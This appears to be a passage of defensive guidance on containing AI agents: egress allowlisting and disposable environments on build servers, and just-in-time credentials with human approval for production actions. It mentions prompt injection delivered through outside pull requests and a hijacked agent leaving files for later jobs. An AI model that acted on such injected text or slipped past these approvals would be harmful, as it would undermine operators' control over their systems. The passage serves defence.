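A build server compiles and tests code automatically, often whenever someone proposes a change. If it accepts changes from outsiders, an attacker can send text to an agent running on it just by opening a pull request. Build jobs are usually similar enough for a team to list in advance the servers those jobs need, so this is one of the easier places to block connections to any other server, with no exceptions. Deleting the environment after each job also prevents a hijacked agent from leaving files there for the next job.

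For production access, where containment helps least, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends giving an agent credentials only when it needs them and requiring human approval before any high-impact action. It says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Those approvals have to be rare enough to avoid approval fatigue. A team could let an automatic reviewer handle ordinary requests, but it should send every request to delete production data to a person, even if the reviewer considers it safe. If people saw only the requests the reviewer flagged, they couldn't catch the ones it missed.
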